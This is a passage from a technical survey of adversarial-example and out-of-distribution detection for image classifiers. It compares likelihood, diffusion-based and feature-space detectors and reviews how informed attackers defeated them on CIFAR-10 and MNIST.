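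For single images, Serrà and colleagues tried a similar two-sided score, the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the average. With PixelCNN++, it raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.832. On photographs of celebrities' faces (CelebA), it lowered the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.414, which means the faces' log-likelihoods tended to be closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of CIFAR-10's own images.

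A test that uses only the likelihood will fail, whatever its thresholds, when out-of-distribution inputs have almost the same distribution of likelihoods as in-distribution ones. This happened with a PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing and tested on pictures of letters. The typicality test rejected only 1% of letter batches, even with 25 images in each.

### Correcting for simplicity

If simple images get high likelihoods because they are simple, a detector could measure their simplicity and subtract it. Serrà and colleagues did this with an ordinary lossless image compressor. Their score is

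S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high S means that the density model needs more bits than one would expect for a picture this complicated. A house number is cheap for the model but even cheaper for the compressor.

Compressed size alone did about as badly as likelihood, which it tracks closely, with an AUROC of 0.077 on house numbers against 0.083 for PixelCNN++. Taking the difference between the two raised the AUROC to 0.929 with PixelCNN++ and 0.950 with Glow. The choice of compressor matters a lot, since the older PNG format gave only 0.787 with either model. The correction did little for images as complex as those in the training set. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 other classes, it raised the AUROC for PixelCNN++ only from 0.526 to 0.535.

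The difference S is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A compressor that needs L bits for a picture implicitly gives it a probability of 2^−L, so S compares a model of CIFAR-10 with a model of images in general. Ren and colleagues (2019) had suggested a ratio whose second model is trained on randomly corrupted copies of the training images. According to Serrà and colleagues, this second model captures the background, such as the empty black area around a digit, and the ratio cancels the background's contribution. They list an AUROC of 0.912 for this method on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) lists 0.064 for a likelihood ratio computed with Glow on the same two datasets. The method's performance seems to depend on which two models are compared.

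### Density depends on the coordinates

All of this might look like a list of faults in imperfect models, which better training would remove. There is a deeper objection, associated with Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh, that even a perfect density cannot settle which inputs are abnormal. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how one measures volume. If v = g(u) relabels the values of u without losing information, then

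p_v(v) = p_u(u) / |g′(u)|

and the dividing factor differs from point to point.

Image files, for example, store brightness on a curved scale, and the physical intensity of the light is roughly the stored value raised to the power 2.2. Converting to physical intensity divides a picture's density by 2.2u^1.2 for each colour value u. Suppose two pictures have the same density on the stored scale, but every value in the second is half the corresponding value in the first. The conversion raises the second picture's log density relative to the first's by 1.2 bits per value, or nearly 3,700 bits in all. This is more than the gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10, even though neither the pictures nor how often they occur has changed. A suitable relabelling can reorder the densities almost arbitrarily.

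The argument about coordinates doesn't strictly apply to PixelCNN, which assigns probabilities to discrete images. Relabelling the 256 possible pixel values one-to-one doesn't change an image's probability. PixelCNN still assigns higher probability to house numbers than to the kind of images it was trained on, so the choice of coordinates can't be the whole explanation.

The argument favours ratios, because relabelling divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But a ratio needs a second distribution, and choosing one means specifying in advance what abnormal inputs look like. A compressor is a reasonable stand-in for a distribution over other kinds of image. For adversarial examples, the natural second distribution would be that of adversarial examples themselves, so the defender would still need samples of attacks.

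### Why PixelCNN still caught the attacks

Despite these failures, PixelCNN worked well against unaware attackers, where one fixed threshold caught 99.7% of PGD images. The difference is probably due to fine detail. An attack adds irregular detail to a normal picture, as random noise does, so the picture takes more bits to encode. A house number differs from the training data in its subject but has less fine detail, so it takes fewer bits.

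Serrà and colleagues' results support this at the two extremes, since the same PixelCNN++ that accepted house numbers as in-distribution detected pure noise perfectly. Extending the result from pure noise to a perturbation of 8 colour levels is an inference. Neither they nor Nalisnick and colleagues tested adversarial inputs, so the explanation combines results from separate experiments.

The variance formula alone also does not explain why random noise is easy to detect. Noise of up to 8 levels adds 24 to the variance of a pixel value, measured in squared colour levels. The CIFAR-10 variances above are about 4,000 per pixel value on the same scale, so the noise raises them by only 0.6%, whereas house numbers have 11% to 21% less variance than CIFAR-10. If only total variance mattered, the noise would be almost undetectable. It is easy to detect because it adds variance in directions where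 photographs hardly vary.

If this account is right, simple images should be the easiest to attack without detection. The replication of PixelDefend's detector used a threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension. An image that starts at 2 bits per dimension can gain about 8,200 bits in total before it crosses that threshold, while one that starts at 4 can gain only about 2,100. Smooth perturbations should also be harder to detect than speckled ones of the same size.

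Correcting for complexity could weaken the defence against attacks, because an adversarial pattern makes a picture harder to compress as well as less likely under the density model. The subtraction in S therefore removes part of the signal used to detect the attack. S still rises if the negative log-likelihood grows more than the compressed length, but Serrà and colleagues' experiments do not show whether this happens for small perturbations.

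### Scores from diffusion models

Diffusion models generate better images than Glow or PixelCNN, but their likelihoods have the same flaw. Barkley and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.091 for plain diffusion likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Recent detectors therefore use other quantities that a diffusion model provides. Its network D takes a noisy picture x_t, made by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a clean one, and estimates the clean picture. For an ideal network,

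D(x_t) = x_t + σ² ∇log p(x_t)

so the network also gives the direction in which the log-density of noisy images rises fastest, and how steeply.

*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how uncertain the network is about the clean picture. Many clean pictures could have produced a given noisy one, and their covariance matrix equals σ² times the derivative of D. If the input is unlike the training data, these pictures should on average be more spread out. At several noise levels, EigenScore adds up the few largest eigenvalues of the matrix, which are the variances along its most uncertain directions. Over 12 pairs of datasets drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, it averaged 0.869, and the best competing method averaged 0.817. The most interesting pair is CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where it scored 0.884 and no competitor exceeded 0.618, though it scored only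 0.652 with the two datasets swapped. The main results also rely on a validation set to choose the noise levels and the way of averaging. With one fixed setting, the overall average was 0.834.

SCOPED is a typicality test for single images. It divides the squared length of the gradient ∇log p by the curvature of the log-density, meaning the negative sum of its second derivatives. These two quantities have equal averages over samples from the distribution. For the Gaussian described earlier, the ratio is r²/3,072, which is close to 1 where samples lie and 0 at the centre, so a low ratio reveals a point whose density is too high to be typical. SCOPED then checks how common the input's ratio is among normal images. Its average score over nine pairs was 0.892, below the 0.918 of DiffPath, an earlier method that follows an image's path through the diffusion process. However, SCOPED needs less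 computation, with two ordinary passes through the network and two derivative computations per image, against ten passes for DiffPath.

A third idea uses symmetry. If a dataset looks much the same when flipped, rotated or slightly shifted, then flipping a picture should flip its gradient. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) transforms the noisy picture, computes the gradient, undoes the transformation and measures how far the result is from the original gradient. Its average over the same nine pairs was 0.908. The paper also uses the method to find ships in radar images of the sea, with a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs.

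*Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reduces each image to two numbers: the total squared size of the network's noise estimates over all noise levels, and the total squared change in those estimates between successive levels. The detector then measures how close these numbers are to those of about 100 normal reference images. It averaged 0.937 over 12 pairs, against 0.931 for DiffPath. Its practical advantage is that one model, trained only on celebrity faces, works for every task without retraining.

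| Method | What it measures | Average AUROC | Best rival in the same paper | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore (Shoushtari and colleagues) | Uncertainty about the clean image | 0.869 (12 pairs) | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.884 |
| SCOPED (Barkley and colleagues) | Gradient size relative to curvature | 0.892 (9 pairs) | 0.928 | 0.814 | 0.477 |
| GEPC (Rouzoumka and colleagues) | Broken symmetry of the gradient | 0.908 (9 pairs) | 0.928 | 0.842 | 0.554 |
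| *Geometry over Density* (Li and colleagues) | Size and smoothness of noise estimates | 0.937 (12 pairs) | 0.931 | 0.951 | 0.547 |

All four methods avoid plain likelihood's worst error on images of house numbers. Only EigenScore does much better than chance on CIFAR-100, whose images differ from the training images only in subject.

Results for the same method vary too much between papers for the rows to be read as a ranking. DDPM-OOD, which flags images that a diffusion model reconstructs badly, has an AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN of 0.944 in Shoushtari and colleagues' comparison, 0.390 in Rouzoumka and colleagues' and 0.085 in Li and colleagues'. Differences in the diffusion model's training data probably explain some of this variation. Li and colleagues also give two figures for their own method on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, 0.547 in the main results and 0.774 in a later discussion.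 With discrepancies this large, a lead of 0.006 over DiffPath is weak evidence that a method is better.

None of the four papers includes adversarial inputs in its main experiments, so their results don't directly show whether the methods detect attacks. I doubt the gains would carry over. An adversarial picture of a cat is closer to the training data than anything in CIFAR-100, and most of these methods do badly even on CIFAR-100. They also add noise to the picture before taking measurements, and at all but the lowest levels that noise could hide a perturbation of a few colour steps. However, a speckled pattern that lowers a PixelCNN likelihood by thousands of bits might well disturb a diffusion model's gradients at low noise.

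## What other measures of distance from the training data are used?

Most later detectors for image classifiers score the classifier's internal features instead of the pixels. Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called features. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, for example, produces 512 features, and the network computes its logits directly from these. Training pulls the features of pictures with the same label closer together, so distances between features reflect what pictures show much better than PixelCNN's likelihood does, which depends mostly on fine texture.

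Comparing features can also help detect attacks. To get a picture of a cat labelled "dog", an attacker has to move its features to the dog side of a boundary, however small the change in pixels. If the features land where those of real dogs are rare, a detector can notice this by comparing them with the features of training images labelled "dog". But the attacker can use gradients both to cross the boundary and to move the features towards those of real dogs, and attackers who knew about these detectors later got past several of them.

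### Crowding and disagreement

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how crowded the space around an input's features is. Let φ(x) be the features of x in the last hidden layer, and let X_c be the set of training images with the label c that the network predicts for x. The kernel density score is

K(x) = (1/|X_c|) Σ over s in X_c of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²)

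A training image with the same features as x contributes 1 to the sum, one at distance σ contributes 0.37, and one at 3σ contributes about 0.0001. A low score means that x has few close neighbours among the training images of the class assigned to it. At least one widely read restatement of the formula omits the minus sign in the exponent, which would make the most distant images contribute most and give outliers a high density.

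Their other score measures uncertainty instead of distance. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. If the defender leaves it on after training, each run on the same picture gives slightly different class probabilities. With T runs that give probability vectors p₁, …, p_T and an average vector p̄, the score is

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖pᵣ‖² − ‖p̄‖²

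which is the variance of the probabilities, added up over the classes. If every run gives the same answer, U is 0. If half the runs are certain of "cat" and half are certain of "dog", U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This score can help when an adversarial example lies close enough to real images of the wrong class to have a normal density, but also close to a boundary, where small changes to the network alter the label.

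Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores with logistic regression, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each score. They reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.93 on standard image datasets, against attackers who did not know about the detector. They counted images with random noise as normal, so the detector had to distinguish attacks from both noisy and clean images. PixelDefend's detector would fail this test because it rejects nearly all noisy images.

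### How many directions the neighbours fill

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at how distances to neighbours grow. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of evenly spread points inside it. In a space of m dimensions, the number grows by a factor of 2^m, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. If r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, the usual estimate is

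LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

If a point on a sheet has four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.87 and 1, the formula gives 3.4. This is a crude estimate of the sheet's true dimension of 2, because there are so few neighbours. If the point is then lifted to a height of 2 above the sheet, the distances become 2.06, 2.12, 2.18 and 2.24, and the estimate rises to 25. It rises because the neighbours are now all about equally far away, as they would be in a space with many dimensions.

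If natural images lie near a thin data manifold and attacks push them off it, adversarial examples should score unusually high. Ma and colleagues computed the score at every layer, using neighbours from small random batches, and trained a logistic regression on these scores. The resulting detector outperformed kernel density and dropout uncertainty on five attacks and three datasets. Here too, the attackers did not know about the detector. The method needs no density model, but it needs labelled examples of attacks to fit the regression.

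### Distance in units of normal variation

The most widely used feature score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They modelled the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

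M(x) = min over classes c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation relative to how much normal features vary in that direction. For example, two features might each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 and a class mean at (0, 0). They usually rise and fall together, so the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where both change equally, but only 0.1 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls.

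| Point | Squared Euclidean distance | Variance in that direction | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 2) | 8 | 1.9 | 8 / 1.9 = 4.2 |
| B = (1, −1) | 2 | 0.1 | 2 / 0.1 = 20 |

Euclidean distance ranks A as more unusual than B, but Mahalanobis distance ranks B as much more unusual, because normal images almost never combine the two features the way B does. Speckle lowers an image's likelihood for the same reason.

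Lee and colleagues computed this distance at several layers and combined the results with logistic regression. Before measuring, they moved each input slightly towards the nearest class, which tends to widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs. They reported better results than earlier detectors on foreign images and adversarial examples, though the attackers were again unaware of the detector.

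The shared covariance matrix averages over the classes, so if the features of one class vary widely and those of another hardly vary, it is too strict for the first and too lenient for the second. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, criticise it for this and because ordinary covariance estimates are sensitive to bad training data. They give each class its own matrix, built from a shared part and a class-specific part. To estimate it, they keep only the h observations whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning the tightest cloud. A common choice of h is 75% of the data. A few corrupted training images then cannot stretch the cloud and make distant inputs look normal. This protects the detector against faulty training data, which is a different problem from an attacker who alters inputs later.

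### Does the prediction survive a small change?

Consistency checks need no model of normal data. Xu, Evans and Qi (2018), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran the classifier on the original picture and on simplified copies, then measured how much the class probabilities changed. For simplifying filters s₁, s₂ and so on, the score is

max over j of ‖p(x) − p(sⱼ(x))‖₁

where p is the vector of class probabilities and the double bars add up the absolute differences. The score runs from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for confident predictions of different classes. One filter stores colours with fewer bits. Keeping 5 bits out of 8 leaves 32 levels about 8 steps apart, so rounding often erases a change of two or three steps. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and a third filter averages patches of the picture that look alike.

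The idea is that an ordinary image of a cat still looks like a cat after a filter mildly simplifies it, while an adversarial pattern depends on fine detail that the filter destroys. The defender still has to choose the filters and a threshold, and the results depend heavily on these choices.

*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) applies two measures of distance to the same picture. Its detector rescales the network's features to be positive and add up to 1, then finds the nearest class average c under each measure. The first measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence Σ cᵢ log(cᵢ/pᵢ), where p is now the rescaled feature vector. It reacts to small changes spread over many features. The second is the number of features that differ from the class average by more than a set fraction of the mean difference, which reacts to large changes in a few features. If the nearest class differs between the two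 measures, the detector rejects the input.

They prove that, under certain conditions, no change to the features within a fixed length can make both measures favour the same wrong class. The conditions include that the class averages differ enough and that no feature changes by more than 3/16 of its original value. The theorem does not cover every permitted attack, because an attacker's perturbation budget limits the change in pixels, and a small change in pixels can cause a large change in features.

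On CIFAR-10, 3,345 test images met the theorem's separation condition at a budget of 2 colour steps, and the detector caught every PGD attack on them. With CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, only 510 of 5,000 Tiny-ImageNet images met the condition. An extended version of the detector reached a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97 over all CIFAR-10 test images, so it apparently caught 97% of attacks. But in a separate comparison with earlier detectors, the same version at the same budget caught only 71% of PGD attacks, 74% of FGSM attacks and 69% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. This comparison counted only images that the detector had accepted before the attack, so its figures are closer to what a defender needs to know. The description of the experiments doesn't make clear whether the attacks targeted both distance measures, so it is safest to assume that the results cover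 only attackers who don't know about the detector.

Li and Shoukry also found that adding a third distance measure raised the detection rate with CLIP without making the detector better at recognising adversarial inputs. The attacks had damaged the features so badly that the three measures assigned classes almost at random. The measures therefore rarely agreed, which led the detector to reject the inputs.

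### Testing a batch instead of a picture

The scores described so far judge one input at a time. A two-sample test instead asks whether a whole set of inputs could have come from the same distribution as the training data. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With a Gaussian kernel k, which measures the similarity of two inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, its square is

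MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x and x′ come from one distribution and y and y′ from the other. If the distributions are the same, inputs are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the result is 0. Real samples never give exactly 0, so they resampled the data 10,000 times to find how large the value gets by chance, and rejected a set if its p-value was below 0.05.

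Grosse and colleagues called an attack confidently detected at a given set size if the test rejected the null hypothesis in all 200 repetitions. On handwritten digits, this took 50 images for FGSM, 100 for an attack that changes a few influential pixels (about 16 on average), and 10 for an attack on a linear classifier. The test missed an attack on decision trees, which changed about one pixel per image, even with 500 images. The test also worked on Android malware and medical data, with 10 to 50 inputs. None of these attacks was designed to evade the test, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that optimisation-based attacks could defeat their approach.

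Their measurements also show that a high MMD does not necessarily indicate an attack. The MMD between ordinary test digits and training digits was 0.105. FGSM with a large budget raised it to 0.603, but harmless blurring raised it further, to 1.021.

Because the test cannot identify which inputs in a set are adversarial, Grosse and colleagues added an extra "outlier" class to the classifier and trained it on adversarial examples. When they attacked the enlarged digit classifier, it assigned the outlier class to over 99.7% of FGSM images and 84% of images from the attack on influential pixels. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. Like the regressions of Ma and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, this approach needs examples of attacks in advance.

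Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, made batch tests work with fewer images. They argue that MMD mainly compares averages, while attacks often change how widely features spread and how unstable they are. Their test therefore combines two other statistics, both computed from the last hidden layer. One compares the spread of the two sets, measured as

V = average k(x, x) − average k(x, x′)

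With a Gaussian kernel, the first term is 1, so V is 1 minus the average similarity between different images. The other statistic adds random noise to each image several times, records how the image's features vary together, and applies the MMD formula to these patterns of variation.

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, using PGD with a budget of 4 colour steps and a 5% false-alarm rate on clean batches. With ten adversarial images in a batch, a recent MMD test on features detected the attack 29% of the time, while USAD detected it every time. They also tried an informed attacker, who raised the classifier's loss while reducing USAD's own statistic. USAD still detected 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of twenty. With the spread statistic alone, detection on batches of ten fell from 100% to 18.6%. USAD's results are good, but they come from one type of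 adaptive attack, and a better one could lower them.

Attackers can also avoid sending their images together. USAD detected 90% of batches of 50 that contained 20 adversarial images, but only 35% of those that contained ten. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, only about 5% of batches of 50 contain any adversarial inputs, and most of those contain just one. A batch test can give early warning of a sustained attack, but it offers little protection against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

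### Can one threshold catch both foreign images and attacks?

Lee and colleagues' method uses the same kind of score for both problems, but it learns the weights of the layers from examples of the abnormal inputs it has to detect. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) tested how much this tuning matters and proposed MACS, an alternative without it.

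MACS tracks how a network arrives at its label. For each selected layer, it compresses the features, sorts them into clusters and looks up which labels the training images in those clusters had. The resulting label probabilities for all the selected layers form a map of the decision. The score is the cosine similarity between this map and the typical map for the predicted label, which MACS builds from training images that the network classified correctly with high confidence. If an adversarial image of a cat resembles a cat in the early layers and a dog only in later ones, its map will differ from the typical map for dogs.

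The two classifiers, the convolutional network VGG16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, were trained on CIFAR-100. The foreign images were house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of places (Places365). The attackers did not know about the detectors and had a budget of 8 colour steps. Each cell below gives the AUROC for VGG16 first and ViT-B/16 second. In the last two columns, "same" means the Mahalanobis detector was trained on the kind of abnormal input it was tested on, and "other" means it was trained on the other foreign dataset or the other three attacks.

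| Abnormal input | Confidence | Feature squeezing | MACS | Mahalanobis, tuned on same | Mahalanobis, tuned on other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.03 |
| SVHN | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.51 |
| BIM | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.83 |
| PGD | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.98 |
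| Carlini-Wagner | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| DeepFool | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.97 |

The Mahalanobis detector performs almost as well when it is trained on attacks other than the ones it is tested on, but it can fail badly when it is tuned on one kind of out-of-distribution image and tested on another. On the transformer, a detector tuned on house numbers scored 0.03 on photographs of places, which means it nearly always ranked them as more normal than in-distribution test images. The weights that separate one kind of out-of-distribution image from normal images can evidently reverse the ranking for another kind.

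Confidence does very well against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool because, with the settings used here, these attacks left the wrong label only slightly ahead of the right one. An attacker could remove that advantage by requiring a more confident error. Feature squeezing also did well on all four attacks, but it took about 290 times as long as the VGG16 classifier, mainly because of the patch-averaging filter. MACS added 2.8 times the classifier's running time. In Li and Shoukry's comparison on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught all PGD attacks but only 5% of FGSM and 14% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. They measured detection at one threshold instead of AUROC and used a smaller budget, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the method depends heavily on its settings.

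A high AUROC can also hide a poor result at any usable threshold. Capelli and colleagues set one threshold for each method so that 95% of correctly classified normal images passed, without using any abnormal inputs. This is the share of abnormal inputs that then got through:

| Classifier and method | Places365 | SVHN | BIM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, MACS | 44% | 46% | 77% | 73% | 50% | 36% |
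| VGG16, feature squeezing | 67% | 47% | 28% | 32% | 16% | 67% |
| ViT-B/16, MACS | 40% | 34% | 51% | 53% | 30% | 23% |
| ViT-B/16, feature squeezing | 51% | 20% | 37% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

One threshold can therefore catch some of both, but in every row, about half or more of at least one kind of input gets through. A Mahalanobis detector tuned only to separate the network's correct answers from its mistakes did much worse, and on the transformer it accepted 92% to 95% of the attacks. The best Mahalanobis results depend on knowing roughly what the abnormal inputs will look like, which loses the main advantage of modelling only normal data.

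### Moving a detector to another network

A detector that reads a classifier's internal features is specific to that classifier, because another network arranges its features differently. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tries to reuse a detector after replacing the classifier. The detector takes features from four stages of the network, compresses each set to 128 numbers, and learns which patterns of similarity between the stages indicate an attack. It trains on clean images and PGD examples, so it is one of the detectors that need known attacks.

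For the new classifier, the method keeps the part that recognises these patterns and trains small adapters to convert the new network's features into a form that part can use. The adapters also use the old network's features for the same picture, so the defender has to run both networks on every input. The experiments tested three moves between networks and used CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (another set of photographs in ten classes). The informed attackers had a budget of 8 colour steps and maximised the classifier's loss minus the detector's loss for the label "clean".

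Without adaptation, the old detector had an average AUROC of 0.299 on the new network, worse than guessing. With adaptation it reached 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch. With only 1% of the new training data, training from scratch did better (0.789 against 0.764). At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the adapted detector judged an average of 70.8% of inputs correctly, so it still missed many attacks or raised many false alarms.

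The attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been. An attack that takes many steps should evade a detector at least as well as one that takes a single step, but the adapted detector did best against the 100-step attack (0.912) and worst against single-step FGSM (0.836). This may be because the attack objective gives equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. Once the classifier is fooled, a longer attack may keep using its budget to raise confidence in the wrong label instead of making the input look normal to the detector.

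## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

An informed attacker needs only one altered image that stays within the perturbation limit, gets the wrong label and passes the detector. A detector therefore adds protection only if no such image exists or attackers can't find one.

A usable detector accepts nearly all clean images, so it usually accepts the original image, and a standard attack can find images within ε of the original that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker needs one image that does both, which means raising the classifier's loss while keeping the detector's score in the accepted range. A CIFAR-10 image can change in 3,072 independent directions, and for very small steps only one of them, the gradient of the score, affects the score. Unless the two goals require exactly opposite changes to the image, some small step raises the loss without changing the score.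 This argument covers only small steps and smooth scores, so it doesn't guarantee success within ε, but it suggests that we shouldn't expect adding one more score to a system to stop a determined attacker.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a single successful attack refutes a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

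### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They measured the average L2 size of the change an attacker needed, with and without the detector. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector, mostly because the designers had tested them against weak attacks.

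Grosse and colleagues added an "outlier" class to their classifier to catch adversarial examples. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of Carlini-Wagner attacks when the attacker didn't know about the defence, and the classifier labelled half of the rest correctly. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the enlarged classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only 10%. Keeping the parameters secret hardly helped. An attacker who trained a substitute model on separate data succeeded 98% of the time, with changes 4% larger than the same kind of attack needed against an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, for which Grosse and colleagues had made no claims, the classifier caught 70% of attacks by attackers who didn't know about the defence, but it also rejected 40% of clean images.

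A detector that read the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, the best trained version caught 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%. Another design passed each image through a chain of simple classifiers, one per layer, and rejected the image if any classifier flagged it as adversarial. Its first stage had caught 80% of attacks by an older method with no false alarms. When used against Carlini-Wagner images, the full chain wrongly rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

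| Detector | Images | Result against an unaware attacker | Average change needed without the detector | Average change needed by an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra outlier class | MNIST | 98.5% caught | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network reading pixels | MNIST | 98% accuracy | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
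| Kernel density | MNIST | Attacks detectable | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 95% caught | About a fifth of 1.1 | 1.1 |

Kernel density, which measures how crowded the features around an input are, required attackers to make larger changes to MNIST images than any other detector, large enough that people begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10 it failed even when the attacker did nothing to evade it. In 80% of cases the adversarial image had a higher density than the original, so the detector would have rated it as more normal. The batch test of Grosse and colleagues needed only 50 digits to detect FGSM, but it missed the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST in sets of 100 and on CIFAR-10 even in a set of 10,000.

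Dropout uncertainty was the hardest detector to evade. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. A revised attack succeeded 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large, though people still could not see them. Evasion is difficult because the attacker can't predict which units the network will switch off on a given run, so the change has to fool many slightly different networks, which is about as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen.

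### The border pixels of MNIST

One of the ten detectors, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The last patterns, along which real digits hardly vary, contributed far more to adversarial digits than to real ones. This looked like evidence that attacks push images off the training distribution.

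Carlini and Wagner reproduced the result and then examined the patterns. MNIST digits are centred on a black background, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns consist mainly of these border pixels and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An ordinary attack changes pixels across the whole image, including the border, where any nonzero value is extremely unusual for an MNIST digit.

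The difference was real, but it came from the border around the MNIST digits. The same analysis found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border. Attacks on MNIST don't need the border either. When Carlini and Wagner tested a classifier that used only the first 25 patterns, adversarial examples still existed, and they were easier to produce than on almost any ordinary convolutional network.

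Any score that divides by the normal variation in a direction, as the Mahalanobis distance does, has the same weakness. A direction with almost no variation can dominate the score, and the attacker only has to avoid changes in that direction to evade detection.

### The re-test of local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues tried an informed attack on their own score, which estimates how many directions an input's neighbours spread out in, and it succeeded 0% of the time. Athalye and colleagues saw this as a warning sign, because the attack could change the input by any amount. It could have replaced a picture of a cat with a real picture of a dog, which is as normal as any other picture. The 0% success rate therefore meant that the attack's search had got stuck.

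The cause was that the score depends on an input's nearest neighbours, which change as the input moves. The gradient only shows how to adjust the distances to the current neighbours, so its direction becomes wrong once other training images are nearer. Athalye and colleagues call this kind of problem an obfuscated gradient, meaning that a gradient exists, or seems to, but following it doesn't lead to the adversarial examples that exist. They examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference, including PixelDefend, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly.

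They defeated this score without repairing the gradient. They attacked the classifier alone, as an unaware attacker would, but continued until the classifier was highly confident in the wrong label. With a budget of about 4 colour steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the attacked images as normal, compared with 98% of clean ones. The high dimensionality scores apparently resulted from attacks stopping just past the decision boundary. Ma and colleagues had told them that the score was meant for studying adversarial examples and not as a defence, so the result is mainly evidence against using it as a defence.

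### Detectors that had already faced informed attacks

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against attackers who knew about the defence, compared with almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, including several detectors, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them.

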